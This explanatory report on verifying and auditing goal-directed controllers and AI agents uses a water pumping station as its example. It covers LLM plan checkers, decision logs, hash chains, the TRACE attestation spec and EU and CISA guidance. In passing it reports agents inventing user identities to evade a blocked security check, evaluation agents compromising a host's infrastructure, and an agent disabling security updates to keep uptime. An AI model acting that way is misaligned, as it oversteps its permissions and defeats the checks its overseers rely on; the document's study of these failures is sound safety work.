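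The cause of a failure may be unclear even when the goal is well documented. Barrett and colleagues describe a spacecraft that must keep at least 4 watts of power in reserve. If the reserve drops to 2 watts, the software detects the failure, but nothing links that goal directly to the goals that use the power, so the simplest safe response is to cancel every request. The models can also become large. One rover test, in which the vehicle waited, turned, drove three metres and parked, involved 54 interacting state variables.

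A goal can be written down and still be wrong. A reviewer can read "least energy cost" before the pumps run, but will object only if they think of the danger of fire.

### Letting a language model propose the plan

A large language model has no list of beliefs or guards for a checker to explore. Its input can be almost any text, and its choices come from numerical weights that nobody wrote. It can give reasons for a choice, but those reasons may not describe what caused the choice. The methods that worked for the satellites therefore do not transfer to the model itself.

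One response is to limit learned components to narrower tasks. Luckcuck and colleagues would use neural networks for tasks such as classifying images and leave the main decisions to a BDI agent. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) allows a language model to suggest beliefs and draft plans, but the surrounding software uses explicit rules to determine whether to adopt them. The software also monitors whether the conditions for a plan still hold and determines when the agent should reconsider.

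NASA used a similar division of work on Mars in December 2025. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, JPL engineers used Anthropic's language model Claude to write driving commands for the Perseverance rover. R&D World reports that the commands were in the same markup language human drivers use. The engineers ran them through a software replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*. The rover then drove 210 metres on one day and 246 metres two days later. The engineers' simulation covered a particular route, whereas a model checker explores every path its model allows.

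*Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (2025) describes a similar design for a plant with four tanks and a central pump. When a fault such as a leak occurs, a language model proposes pump and valve settings, and a simulation tests them.

Other designs require the plan to be in a formal language. The most common is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, in which each action has preconditions that must hold before it and effects that hold afterwards. A later version, PDDL3, adds constraints on the whole course of a plan. *SLoSa* (2026), which trains a small language model to plan for robots, treats a plan as successful only if it meets three conditions:

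- every action is possible when its turn comes;
- the sequence of states satisfies all the safety constraints;
- the final state satisfies the goal.

At the pumping station, a language model could propose the night's 32 pump settings, and a checker would reject any schedule that broke the tank's limits. Engineers could then confirm that a schedule was acceptable before using it, though they would not know why the model preferred it to other acceptable schedules. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) also uses a checker's results to train the model, with separate categories for badly written plans, impossible actions, missed goals and broken safety constraints.

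### What the checkers have achieved

The reliability of this arrangement depends greatly on who writes the formal model and the requirements. In the pumping example, engineers write them once, by hand, and the language model supplies only the schedule. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) tested a more ambitious design in which a language model translates both the plan and its goal into formal notation. The model checker NuSMV then decides whether the plan is valid. They compared this with asking the same language model directly whether the plan was valid.

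| Model and method | No verdict | Correct when there was a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with checker | 34.6% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 with checker | 6.9% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5 alone | 0% | 99.6% |

Adding the checker made both models less accurate, probably because translation introduced errors. With GPT-5, the combined method gave the right verdict on about 89 percent of all the plans. Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's formal models passed the check without fully reflecting the plan's intent. The method still lets a reviewer inspect the formal model and repeat the check, which a direct verdict does not, but the checker's guarantee applies only to the translation.

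Other studies also find translation difficult. *TLA+-Bench* (2026) tested translation from ordinary language into TLA+, a notation for specifying systems. Between 1.7 and 18.7 percent of the same outputs counted as correct, depending on the criterion. *LTLGuard* (2026) raised the accuracy of one small model from 68.5 to 78.6 percent by adding symbolic checks to its translations into temporal logic, the kind of notation used for the pumping property. Larger and newer models may do better, but if a translation turns "at least 60 percent" into "at most 60 percent", even a flawless checker will enforce the wrong limit.

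When the requirements are right, formal checks can work well. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce the safety of AI agents' plans. It describes Agent-C, which checks rules about the order of actions while the language model is writing its next action. Agent-C raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7 to 100 percent. The share of tasks GPT-5 completed also rose, from 66.1 to 70.6 percent, because Agent-C makes the model produce a permitted alternative instead of only blocking the forbidden action.

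Blocking alone can produce much worse results. In another study in the review, a system stopped up to 94 percent of unsafe actions by agents that handled customers' transactions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. When the system blocked one unsafe route, the agents found others, such as inventing user identities to get past a security check. Dantas and colleagues caution that this finding comes from a single study. The finding suggests that engineers should check whole plans where they can, because actions approved one at a time may still break a rule or miss the goal when combined.

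Whole plans are harder to check when they are long or the agent revises them as it works. The verified systems in the review handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions, while a software task may take hundreds. The pumping schedule has 32 settings but is unusually easy to check because each setting changes only the water level. An agent that could also operate valves, order repairs and message the fire service would need a much larger formal model, and engineers would have to recheck its plan whenever the agent revised it.

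## The view that decisions must be recorded well enough to audit

Suppose the pumps start at two in the morning, overfill the tank and flood the cellars on the road below. Tests, proofs and a safety case may have made this unlikely, but the residents want to know who is responsible. The owner may have set a bad goal, a technician may have neglected the level sensor, the supplier may have delivered a faulty planner, or an operator may have given the controller a permission it should not have had. The pumps could have received the same commands in all four cases, so a record of the commands alone might not show which one occurred.

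The main argument for decision records is that an outsider can tell the four cases apart only with information from the moment of the decision, such as the sensor reading and the available options. Most of that information disappears within minutes unless the system stores it, and the people who could fill the gaps from memory may be the ones at fault. Without records, an auditor of a script can still consult the approved steps, but nobody approved the steps that a goal-directed controller chose.

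Flight recorders are the usual model for such records. *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, 2021) credits them with a pivotal role in making aviation safe and calls for equivalents in other highly automated systems. The paper adds that investigators also need witnesses, physical evidence and an established procedure. The comparison is limited because an air crash gets months of expert attention, whereas a pump controller that decides every 15 minutes makes 96 decisions a day, few of which anyone will want to examine.

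A record also does not stop the flood it explains. Defenders of record-keeping reply that it can help prevent the next one, and Falco and colleagues cite good evidence that reporting and acting on near misses improves safety. At the pumping station, a near miss might be a night when the float switch cut the power just in time.

### Two records of the same pump start

At its halfway check, the 64-path script starts pump A because the tank has dropped below 65 percent. Its log needs only one line:

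`2027-01-12T02:00:00Z | script 12 | path 23 | level 64.0% | START PUMP A | OK`

The approved script supplies everything else. An auditor looks up path 23 in version 12, finds the rule about 65 percent and sees which engineer approved it.

Now suppose the goal-directed controller starts the same pump at the same moment. Each pump delivers 100 cubic metres an hour, and customers are using 40. A full decision record might look like this:

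| Field | Entry | Auditor's question |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and who set it | Operations manager, 4 January: keep the tank between 60 and 90 percent full at the least energy cost | What was the controller trying to achieve, and who answers for that aim? |
| Observed state | Level 64.0 percent (sensor L1, 01:59:58); demand 40 m³ an hour; both pumps available; cheap power until 05:00; heavy demand forecast from 06:00 | What did it believe, and was that true? |
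| Software and model version | Planner 3.2; tank model 1.7 | Was this the version that engineers approved? |
| Options considered | Off: 63.0 percent at 02:15, £41.20 for the shift. One pump: 65.5 percent, £38.60. Both pumps: 68.0 percent, £39.10 | What else could it have done? |
| Constraints checked | Level between 60 and 90 percent: all options pass. At most six pump starts a shift: this is the second | Did the action break a limit? |
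| Rationale | One pump has the lowest predicted cost (source: the planner's own calculation) | Why did it choose this option? |
| Authority | Controller PLANNER-1 may start either pump without approval until 31 March (operations manager, 4 January) | Who allowed it to act? |
| Action | Start pump A, 02:00:01 | What did it do? |
| Result | Pump A running at 02:00:09; level 65.5 percent at 02:15 | Did the action work as predicted? |

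An auditor can criticise this decision without finding a fault in the software. Running both pumps would have cost 50 pence more and raised the water level further above the 60 percent fire reserve. If the auditor thinks the saving wasn't worth the smaller margin, the mistake is in the goal, and the record shows who set it.

The result field can also reveal a fault that the planner would otherwise mask. If a worn pump A delivered a fifth less water, the level at 02:15 would be 65.0 percent instead of 65.5. A half-point gap on one night could come from the sensor or a few extra showers, but the same gap every night would suggest a problem with the pump.

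When a planner always gives the same answer to the same inputs, the auditor can test the record by replay, which means running the decision again from its recorded inputs. If planner 3.2 does not choose pump A again, the recorded inputs or version must be wrong or incomplete.

AI agents' decisions are harder to record. A language model may choose an action without listing alternatives, so the options field might contain only what the model wrote down. Its rationale may also be an explanation it composed, and whether such explanations are accurate is a separate dispute. The record should therefore state where the options and reasons came from. It should also include the text the model received, the results of its tool calls and the exact version of the underlying model. Replay is weaker evidence for AI agents because they may act differently on the same input.

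### Clocks and identities

Suppose the run-time monitor's log shows an order to stop the pumps at 02:14:30, and the controller's log shows a command to start one at 02:14:31. If the times are right, the controller acted against the monitor's order. But if each clock may be wrong by up to a second, the start command could have come first, in which case the monitor worked as intended. When each clock may be wrong by up to e seconds, nobody can be sure which of two events came first if their timestamps are less than 2e apart. Synchronising both clocks to within a hundredth of a second would settle this case.

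Time zones cause similar trouble, because half past one occurs twice on the night the clocks go back. The draft international standard on AI logging, published by CEN as *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, recommends a standard date format and a way to determine the time zone. It also requires developers to justify the accuracy of their timestamps.

The auditor also has to know who acted. If two AI agents and a night operator share one login, the record shows only that somebody with that login started the pump. Each agent therefore needs its own identity and a secret cryptographic key for signing its entries. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot forge one.

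*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a series from the US standards agency NIST on agents' identity, authentication and authorisation. Authentication checks that an agent is the one it claims to be, while authorisation determines what it may do. If a scheduling agent asks a second agent to start the pump, a useful record should include the names of both agents and the person who gave the scheduling agent its permission. It should also include the software version in a separate field, because a supplier can replace the model while the agent keeps its name.

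### Append-only storage and hash chains

The owner of a flooded station has a motive to alter the log, as does an intruder. One safeguard is append-only storage, which lets a system add entries but not change or delete them. Neither the controller nor the people whose work the log covers should be able to override this restriction. A determined administrator might still alter the log, so engineers also want to be able to detect changes.

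A hash function turns a record of any length into a short number, in such a way that a change to the record almost always changes the number. In a hash chain, the calculation for each entry also includes the previous entry's hash. If H is the function and r(n) is the nth record, then:

h(n) = H(r(n), h(n−1))

In a toy version, the hash starts at 5. For each new entry, the system multiplies the previous hash by 10, adds the tank level and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. Suppose the level briefly reaches 91 percent, outside the permitted band, and someone later changes the entry to 89.

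| Time | True level | Hash | Altered level | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | 87 | 40 | 87 | 40 |
| 02:15 | 91 | 6 | 89 | 4 |
| 02:30 | 88 | 51 | 88 | 31 |

The forger changed only one entry, but that changes what every later hash should be. If the forger leaves the old hashes in place, they no longer match the entries. If the forger recalculates them, the chain looks consistent but ends in 31 instead of 51. The water regulator can detect this if it received the number 51 at half past two. Unless someone outside holds a copy of the hash, a hash chain gives little protection against a person who controls the whole log. Sending the latest hash only once a day would let a forger rewrite up to a day of entries undetected.

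The toy function has only 97 possible results, so a forger could easily find other entries that also end in 51. SHA-256, which is widely used in practice, has 2^256 possible results, and no publicly known method can find two different records with the same result.

A chain protects an entry only after the system has written it. If the level sensor sticks at 62 percent, the chain will preserve that incorrect reading. It also doesn't reveal decisions that the system never recorded. An auditor can look for such gaps by comparing the log with an independent source, such as the station's electricity meter, which would show a pump running when the log contains no start.

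### TRACE and evidence from hardware

An auditor may also doubt that the software named in the record was the software that ran. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), an open specification, addresses this for AI agents. According to the Linux Foundation (2026), the company OPAQUE contributed it on 25 August 2026 after developing it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The foundation now provides neutral governance, and the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, hosts the technical work.

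The evidence starts in the processor. The agent runs in a protected part of memory that the cloud company's administrators cannot read. The chip calculates a hash of the software it loaded there and signs the hash with a key that its manufacturer controls. A separate verifier compares the hash with the expected value and issues a verdict. The sample record in *TRACE v0.1* (2026) combines this verdict with:

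- the agent's identity;
- the model's name, version and hash;
- a hash of the policy that governed the agent, and whether the software enforced it;
- the number of tool calls and a hash of their transcript;
- a link to a public append-only register.

The register is a Merkle tree, in which software hashes records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains. If the register holds a million records, an auditor needs only about 20 hashes to confirm that it includes a particular one.

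OPAQUE argues that a written policy is not evidence that anyone applied it. The company cited a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a security evaluation, compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*). The evaluators' documents could not by themselves prove which controls had stayed in force.

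That is a good argument for TRACE, but OPAQUE's chief executive goes further and says that TRACE can prove what agents actually did. The sample record cannot prove this alone. It contains a hash of the tool transcript, which an auditor can use to check that the transcript is unaltered, but the auditor still has to obtain the transcript. The record also has no fields for the goal, the observed state, the options or the rationale. In the pump example, an auditor could use it to answer the question about versions and part of the question about authority.

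TRACE is also limited by the hardware it supports. Version 0.1, a developer preview that may change, supports certain server processors from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, so it could cover an AI agent in a data centre but not an ordinary level sensor or pump motor. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, though automated software builds can inflate such counts. Several of the backers sell products that TRACE would make more useful.

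### Logging duties in European law

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, let the provider monitor it after sale, and let the deployer monitor its operation. The provider is the organisation that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

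Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change these periods.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), also requires manufacturers to enable two kinds of log. One covers interventions in the control system and new versions of safety software. The other covers safety-related decisions by software in machines whose behaviour can evolve by itself. Both serve only to demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request.

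| Duty | Minimum retention | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12: build in automatic logging | None set in this article | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 19: provider keeps logs | Six months | As for Article 12 |
| AI Act, Article 26: deployer keeps logs | Six months | As for Article 12 |
| Machinery Regulation: log of interventions and safety software versions | Five years after the software upload | 20 January 2027 |
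| Machinery Regulation: data on safety-related decisions | One year after collection | 20 January 2027 |

The AI Act would have applied to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed this. National Law Review lists critical infrastructure among the uses whose deadline is now December 2027.

*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the AI Omnibus also stopped the AI Act's high-risk rules from applying directly to AI in machines. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The list of articles they must reflect includes Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26, so the amendment does not guarantee an equivalent duty for a factory that only uses the machine.

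It is unclear whether the pump controller is high-risk under the AI Act, which covers AI that serves as a safety component in the water supply. The AI Omnibus excluded AI that only optimises performance or efficiency, and a planner that saves electricity fits that description. But it also counted AI as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, and a failed planner could leave the town without water to fight a fire. The owner of a hand-written planner might also argue that it is not an AI system, though the owner of an AI agent would have a weaker case.

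Even if the rules cover this type of controller, they exempt any already in use before December 2027 until someone changes its design significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Six months is a short time to keep records, given some of the harms at the station. If pursuing a bad goal wears out the motors over three years, the records of the early decisions may be gone before anyone looks for them. The AI Office, the EU body that supervises some AI systems directly, has five years to impose penalties for an infringement. It can order an operator to keep data, but the order doesn't help if the operator has already deleted the records.

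### What the logging standards ask for

appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the AI Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record under Article 12. Two standards, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European draft prEN 18229-1, are meant to supply the detail. The European draft refers to the international standard and connects it to the Act. If the EU formally cites the finished European standard, providers that follow it will be legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

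According to Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June 2026, and the European standard, prEN 18229-1, had just gone out for comment. DIN, the German standards body, now uses the number ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still lists the European adoption as a project at the final-draft stage. CEN plans to publish prEN 18229-1 on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first of the AI Act's logging duties applies.

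Under the draft ISO/IEC 24970, developers choose what to log according to risk. An entry can contain a timestamp, the component or person it came from, the type of event, the data and a severity level. Normal operation, automated monitoring and human intervention can all trigger entries. The technical documentation must explain why the developers treated some events as relevant, and what the system does when the log runs out of memory.

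VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association, lists the information an entry must contain. Most of it concerns errors: codes, severity, the operation that failed, attempts to retry, fallbacks and recovery. This would help an engineer diagnose a broken flow meter, but it would be less useful when every component worked and the controller made a poor choice, because the list does not include goals, options or reasons.

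The European draft defines events more broadly, counting an expected change that does not happen, such as a pump failing to start after a command. If the harm from a hazard would be irreversible, the draft requires the provider to keep the logs until people can identify and attribute the harm, which could take much longer than six months.

However, CEN's draft defines traceability under Article 12 more narrowly than supporters of full decision records would like. The logs must contain enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A controller that let the tank fall to 61 percent before a fire, to save a few pounds, could pass both tests. The draft would therefore support a compliance audit, but it might not let an outsider judge whether the decision was reasonable.

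### Who examines the records

Under ISO/IEC 24970, the water company itself, a customer such as the town council, or an outside firm or government agency could audit the controller. The residents have most reason to trust an audit by an outside firm or agency.

Audit criteria can come from the owner's rules, a standard or the law. *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports the publication of BS EN 18286:2026, which sets out the quality management system that the AI Act requires of providers. An auditor could use the standard to check whether a supplier has a working process for risk management and testing. That is evidence about the supplier's organisation, so the auditor would still have to examine individual pump starts.

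Falco and colleagues propose turning laws and good practice into rules with yes-or-no answers. "Every pump start has a record that names the goal, the version and the authority" would be a good candidate, but "The controller made a reasonable choice" would not, because two competent engineers could disagree about whether to spend 50 pence on a fuller tank. Yes-or-no rules make audits cheaper and more consistent, but they may direct attention to whatever is easy to count.

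Their model is financial auditing in the United States, which they consider trustworthy apart from cases of fraud such as Enron, which collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned large consulting fees from the company, and Andersen staff shredded documents about their work for it. An auditor of AI systems who depends on a supplier for other business would have the same conflict of interest.

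How much an audit can achieve often depends on what the auditor can access. An auditor who receives only a selection of logs can check little more than what the supplier wanted to show. To audit the pump controller thoroughly, an auditor would need the complete records, the raw sensor data, the approved versions, a copy of the planner for replay, and interviews with staff. If the controller is an AI agent on a supplier's servers, the supplier may hold the model's inputs while the water company holds the pump commands, so the two sets of records need a common reference number.

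Public authorities can compel some of this access. Under the AI Omnibus, the AI Office's inspectors may enter business premises, copy records and ask staff for explanations. The office may also order companies to give it access to their AI systems and appoint independent outside auditors. These powers apply only to systems the office directly supervises. A private auditor has only the access that a contract provides, so a water company should negotiate that access before buying the controller, when it has more leverage than it would have after a flood.

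### Too many records to read

A year's decision records can fit on an ordinary disk, although one objection to keeping them is that nobody can use so much information. The pump controller makes 35,040 decisions a year, so at 5 kilobytes per record it would produce about 175 megabytes. An AI agent making as many decisions, and storing 4 megabytes of text and tool results for each, would produce about 140 gigabytes.

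Reading the records is the harder part. At five minutes per record, a year of pump decisions would take 2,920 hours, well over a year of one person's working time. Auditors therefore take samples. If 1 percent of decisions have some fault, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one faulty decision. But if a single decision caused the flood, the same sample has less than a 1 percent chance of including it. The auditor should therefore also pick out the nights when the float switch acted, the result differed from the prediction, or a person overrode the controller.

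Busier systems cannot store everything. CEN acknowledges in its text of ISO/IEC 24970 that logging adds cost and complexity and can slow a system down. It allows the logging frequency to vary, for example rising during a cyberattack. It also acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what to log until the system is running. Someone who leaves out the outflow readings may discover after a burst main that they were the most important data. The European draft partly addresses this by requiring providers to keep reassessing which events to log.

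### Privacy, trade secrets and attackers

A decision record can expose people. It may show which operator overrode the controller and how long they took to respond to an alarm, and detailed water readings can reveal when a house is empty. The usual response is to record less. The pump controller needs only the town's total demand, so household readings can be left out. Operators can be listed by code number, with their names stored separately. These measures cannot remove every conflict between privacy and audit, because the authority field exists to identify someone.

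Deleting a name from an old entry would break a hash chain, so engineers can store the name separately and put only a hash of the name and a long random number in the chain. When the law requires deletion, they delete the name and the random number, and the chain still verifies. If the hash covered only the name, anyone could hash the names of all the staff and see which one matched.

Suppliers object that full records would reveal trade secrets, such as their instructions to a language model. Falco and colleagues reply that an independent auditor can examine such material in confidence. A hash can also prove that two auditors examined the same version of a planner without revealing how the planner works, though it doesn't show whether the planner is any good.

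The AI Omnibus supports a similar compromise. It lets the AI Office use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, and requires suppliers of models and components to agree in writing what information and technical access they will give to the provider of a high-risk system. These measures work well for a regulator or a large customer, but they help the flooded residents less, because an auditor bound to confidentiality may be unable to show them the evidence their claim depends on.

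Attackers could use the pump records to learn the limits, the stopping times and the hours when the fire reserve is lowest. They may also want to erase evidence of their own activity, or fill the log with junk so that it stops recording. A hash chain can reveal deletion but doesn't prevent theft. Encryption, narrow access rights and a one-way connection to a separate archive reduce the danger. If an outside body holds only the hashes, attackers can't steal anything useful from it.

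The owner must still decide what the controller should do if its log fails. If it stops the pumps, an attacker can cut off the town's water by attacking the archive. If it keeps running, the attacker can make it act without leaving a record. The station could instead fall back to the 64-path script, which needs only one line per action. An operator could write those lines on paper until somebody repairs the log.

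## What operators of critical infrastructure are told to do

In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, published voluntary principles for AI in operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. Seven other agencies from North America, Europe and New Zealand helped to write them. Under the principles, any process that AI runs should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. A pumping station designed to fall back to its script when the log fails is in the spirit of this advice.

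Most of the guidance operators receive about AI is voluntary too. The EU AI Act is binding, but its duties for infrastructure do not apply until December 2027. Operators must also obey older rules on grid reliability and nuclear safety, whether or not they use AI.

### Where the agencies expect to find AI

The principles use the Purdue model, a long-standing way to arrange a plant's devices and networks in levels, from the sensors at the bottom to the company's offices at the top. The table applies the model to the pumping station.

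| Level | At the pumping station | AI uses that the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Level sensor and pump motors | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controller that switches the pumps | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2 | Operators' screens and supervisory software | Models that detect early signs of a fault and alert staff |
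| 3 | Systems and records for the whole site | Predicting maintenance needs and making recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Company office networks | Language models and AI agents that improve business processes |

Some of these uses are established and others are only possibilities. The agencies place predictive machine learning mostly in levels 0 to 3 and language models in levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. An AI agent that chose the pump settings would therefore operate well below the levels where the agencies expect one.

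The agencies are more direct about safety, saying that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They explain that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions by itself and can invent plausible but false data. This advice would keep an AI agent from replacing the float switch, but it does not settle whether an agent may plan the night's pumping. For ordinary operation, the agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved.

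The principles focus on systems that learn from data. Their advice may also be applied to AI that does not use machine learning, a category in which they include ladder logic, a simple way of programming industrial controllers with fixed rules. A trained model that only raises alarms therefore gets more attention than the hand-written planner that runs the pumps. That emphasis makes sense for problems such as poor training data, but it overlooks the problem that nobody can review the planner's actions in advance.

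### Testing, monitoring and fail-safes in the principles

Before choosing AI, operators should check whether an established technology would meet their needs. If they choose AI, they should test it on dedicated equipment, starting with simple simulations that are quick to repeat. They should then run more realistic tests by connecting the AI to real hardware that is not in service. At the pumping station, engineers might connect the planner to a spare pump controller and a simulated tank. Operators should test the system on the live plant only after completing these steps.

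The principles include a fictional example in which AI predicts the failure of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The operator's measures of success include 25 percent less downtime and 15 percent lower maintenance costs. The example requires false alarms to be rare, but sets no numerical limit on false alarms or missed failures. The only risk it lists is staff replacing equipment too early. A safety engineer would probably also ask what happens when the system misses a failure.

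Once the system is running, operators should keep an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them, and define thresholds for safe behaviour. They should also compare how many false alarms and real faults occur. Suppose a model at the pumping station checks for faults every 15 minutes and wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1 percent of normal checks. This produces about 35 false alarms a year. If the station has two real faults a year and the model catches both, only about one alarm in 18 is real, and operators may start to ignore the alarms.

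The audit trail the agencies suggest for a predictive maintenance system contains timestamps, inputs and outputs. They also want logs to identify the AI separately from people and other machines. A full decision record would also include the goal, the options and the authority to act. The agencies acknowledge that a robust audit trail of AI decisions may be hard to produce, even where regulators require one. They also consider it an open question whether current techniques for explaining AI decisions are adequate for operational technology.

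Several provisions resemble the enforced boundary of run-time assurance. Operators should set thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI, and their safety procedures should include instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI. The agencies also prefer designs that push data out of the plant, so that the AI has no permanent connection back into it. This protects the plant well if the AI only gives advice. A goal-directed controller has to send commands back into the plant, so its owner cannot adopt this protection in full.

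The agencies warn that international AI standards mostly address office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires. An operator can therefore follow all the agencies' advice and still have no accepted way to certify the system.

### The 2026 guidance on AI agents

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced a second voluntary document, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026). Six of the nine agencies wrote it. It covers agents built on large language models, mainly in ordinary computer networks, and refers readers to the earlier principles for governing AI in operational technology.

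The guidance sorts the risks into five categories:

- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than its task requires, so an attacker who compromises one of its tools gains that access too.
- **Design and configuration:** for example, the system checks an agent's permissions only at start-up and continues to rely on them after they should have changed.
- **Behaviour:** an agent pursues its goal in a way that nobody intended. One told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
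- **Structure:** an error or false statement spreads from one agent to others that trust it.
- **Accountability:** nobody can establish which component or design choice caused an action.

Accountability is the category closest to audit. In one of the guidance's scenarios, one agent plans a payment approval or record update, another retrieves information and a third carries out the task, but the result is wrong. The logs are scattered among the agents, so investigators struggle to reconstruct the decision or assign responsibility. Agents can also create other agents without operators noticing, and can act differently when given identical instructions. Their logs may be so long and repetitive that the useful information is hard to find.

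A complete log can also mislead an auditor. In another scenario, an attacker exploits a purchasing agent's broad access to change contracts and approve payments. The log looks legitimate because a trusted agent carried out each action. The same could happen at the pumping station if an attacker tricked a trusted scheduling agent into starting a pump. The signature on the entry would be genuine, so an auditor would need to see the instructions the agent had received.

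ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend measures that draw on several of the five views. They advise operators to keep a combined log of all exchanges between agents, deny agents write access to logs, and have a person review any request to delete records. Before an agent acts, monitoring should compare its current goal with an approved version, which is possible only if the goal is explicit. They also recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that looks for hazards in the interactions between parts of a system, including people. This fits the view that safety is a property of the whole installation.

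### Low-risk tasks in high-risk places

The guidance advises organisations to use AI agents only "for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Yet its opening sentence states that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors" and support mission-critical capabilities. The guidance gives no figures on the number of agents or the tasks they perform.

The two statements are compatible if the agents do harmless work in important organisations, such as summarising emails for a water company. But support for mission-critical capabilities suggests more than that, and the guidance also covers high-stakes actions, for which it recommends that several agents agree and a person approves. These safeguards are useful to an operator who already uses agents for such actions, but they make the advice against doing so less clear.

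Operators also have to decide for themselves what "low-risk" means. The agencies suggest classifying actions by likelihood, potential impact and reversibility. This is harder for a goal-directed system because the risk depends on steps it has not yet chosen. For example, an agent could leave the tank without a supply by booking maintenance for both pumps on the same morning, even though each booking seems harmless. The agencies want designers to prevent agents approved for low-risk tasks from moving into riskier ones. At the station, someone would have to anticipate the problem and add a rule that at least one pump must remain available.

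The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published the Canadian edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), in July and modified it in September. It keeps both the advice and the statement about critical infrastructure.

### Which infrastructure systems the EU AI Act covers

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) sets three conditions for AI in infrastructure to count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The AI must be intended as a safety component. It must help to run an electricity, gas, heating or water supply, a road traffic system, or critical digital infrastructure. And a member state must have designated the organisation using it as critical under a separate EU law on resilience. Identical controllers at two water companies could therefore be classified differently.

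The draft defines a safety component narrowly, as one that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. It may detect danger or urgent maintenance needs, prevent or limit harm, reduce the consequences, or supervise another system that does one of these things. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists examples on both sides of the line:

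| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Water | AI that acts as a pressure sensor in a monitoring system | None listed |
| Electricity | AI that detects anomalies in critical functions such as grid stability | AI that forecasts demand to optimise the grid, where other systems handle safety |
| Gas | None listed | AI that predicts pipeline maintenance, where independent safety systems remain in operation |
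| Digital infrastructure | AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | AI that optimises a network or predicts its load |
| Road traffic | AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | AI that analyses traffic flow but does not directly change the lights |

None of the three conditions depends on whether a system is goal-directed. The traffic examples come closest to making that distinction, because the European Commission treats AI that controls traffic lights more strictly than AI that only supplies analysis. An operator cannot avoid the high-risk class simply by adding human approval. If several AI agents together serve a high-risk purpose, the Commission would assess them as one system, so a supplier could not avoid the class by splitting a risky task into parts that each look harmless.

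The draft tells assessors classifying a system to consider whether a separate system directly protects the infrastructure and could prevent the harm. The float switch could therefore help the owner argue that the pump planner is not high-risk. That argument is reasonable for overflow, but the switch does not preserve the fire reserve.

The Commission published its draft guidelines before the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) became law. The test in the final text is whether a failure would endanger health and safety, which seems broader than the draft's emphasis on directly protecting equipment. Commission guidelines do not bind the courts that interpret the law, so an owner would be unwise to rely on the draft alone.

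The duties for these systems, including technical documentation, human oversight and logging, apply from 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). An AI agent already in use by then could lose its exemption if its supplier replaced the underlying model and the authorities treated the replacement as a significant design change.

### Electricity: AI as an adviser

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding reliability standards for grid companies in the United States. Among other things, companies must have certified operators in their control rooms and, for the most important control systems, test software changes before installing them. These duties apply whether a company uses scripts or AI.

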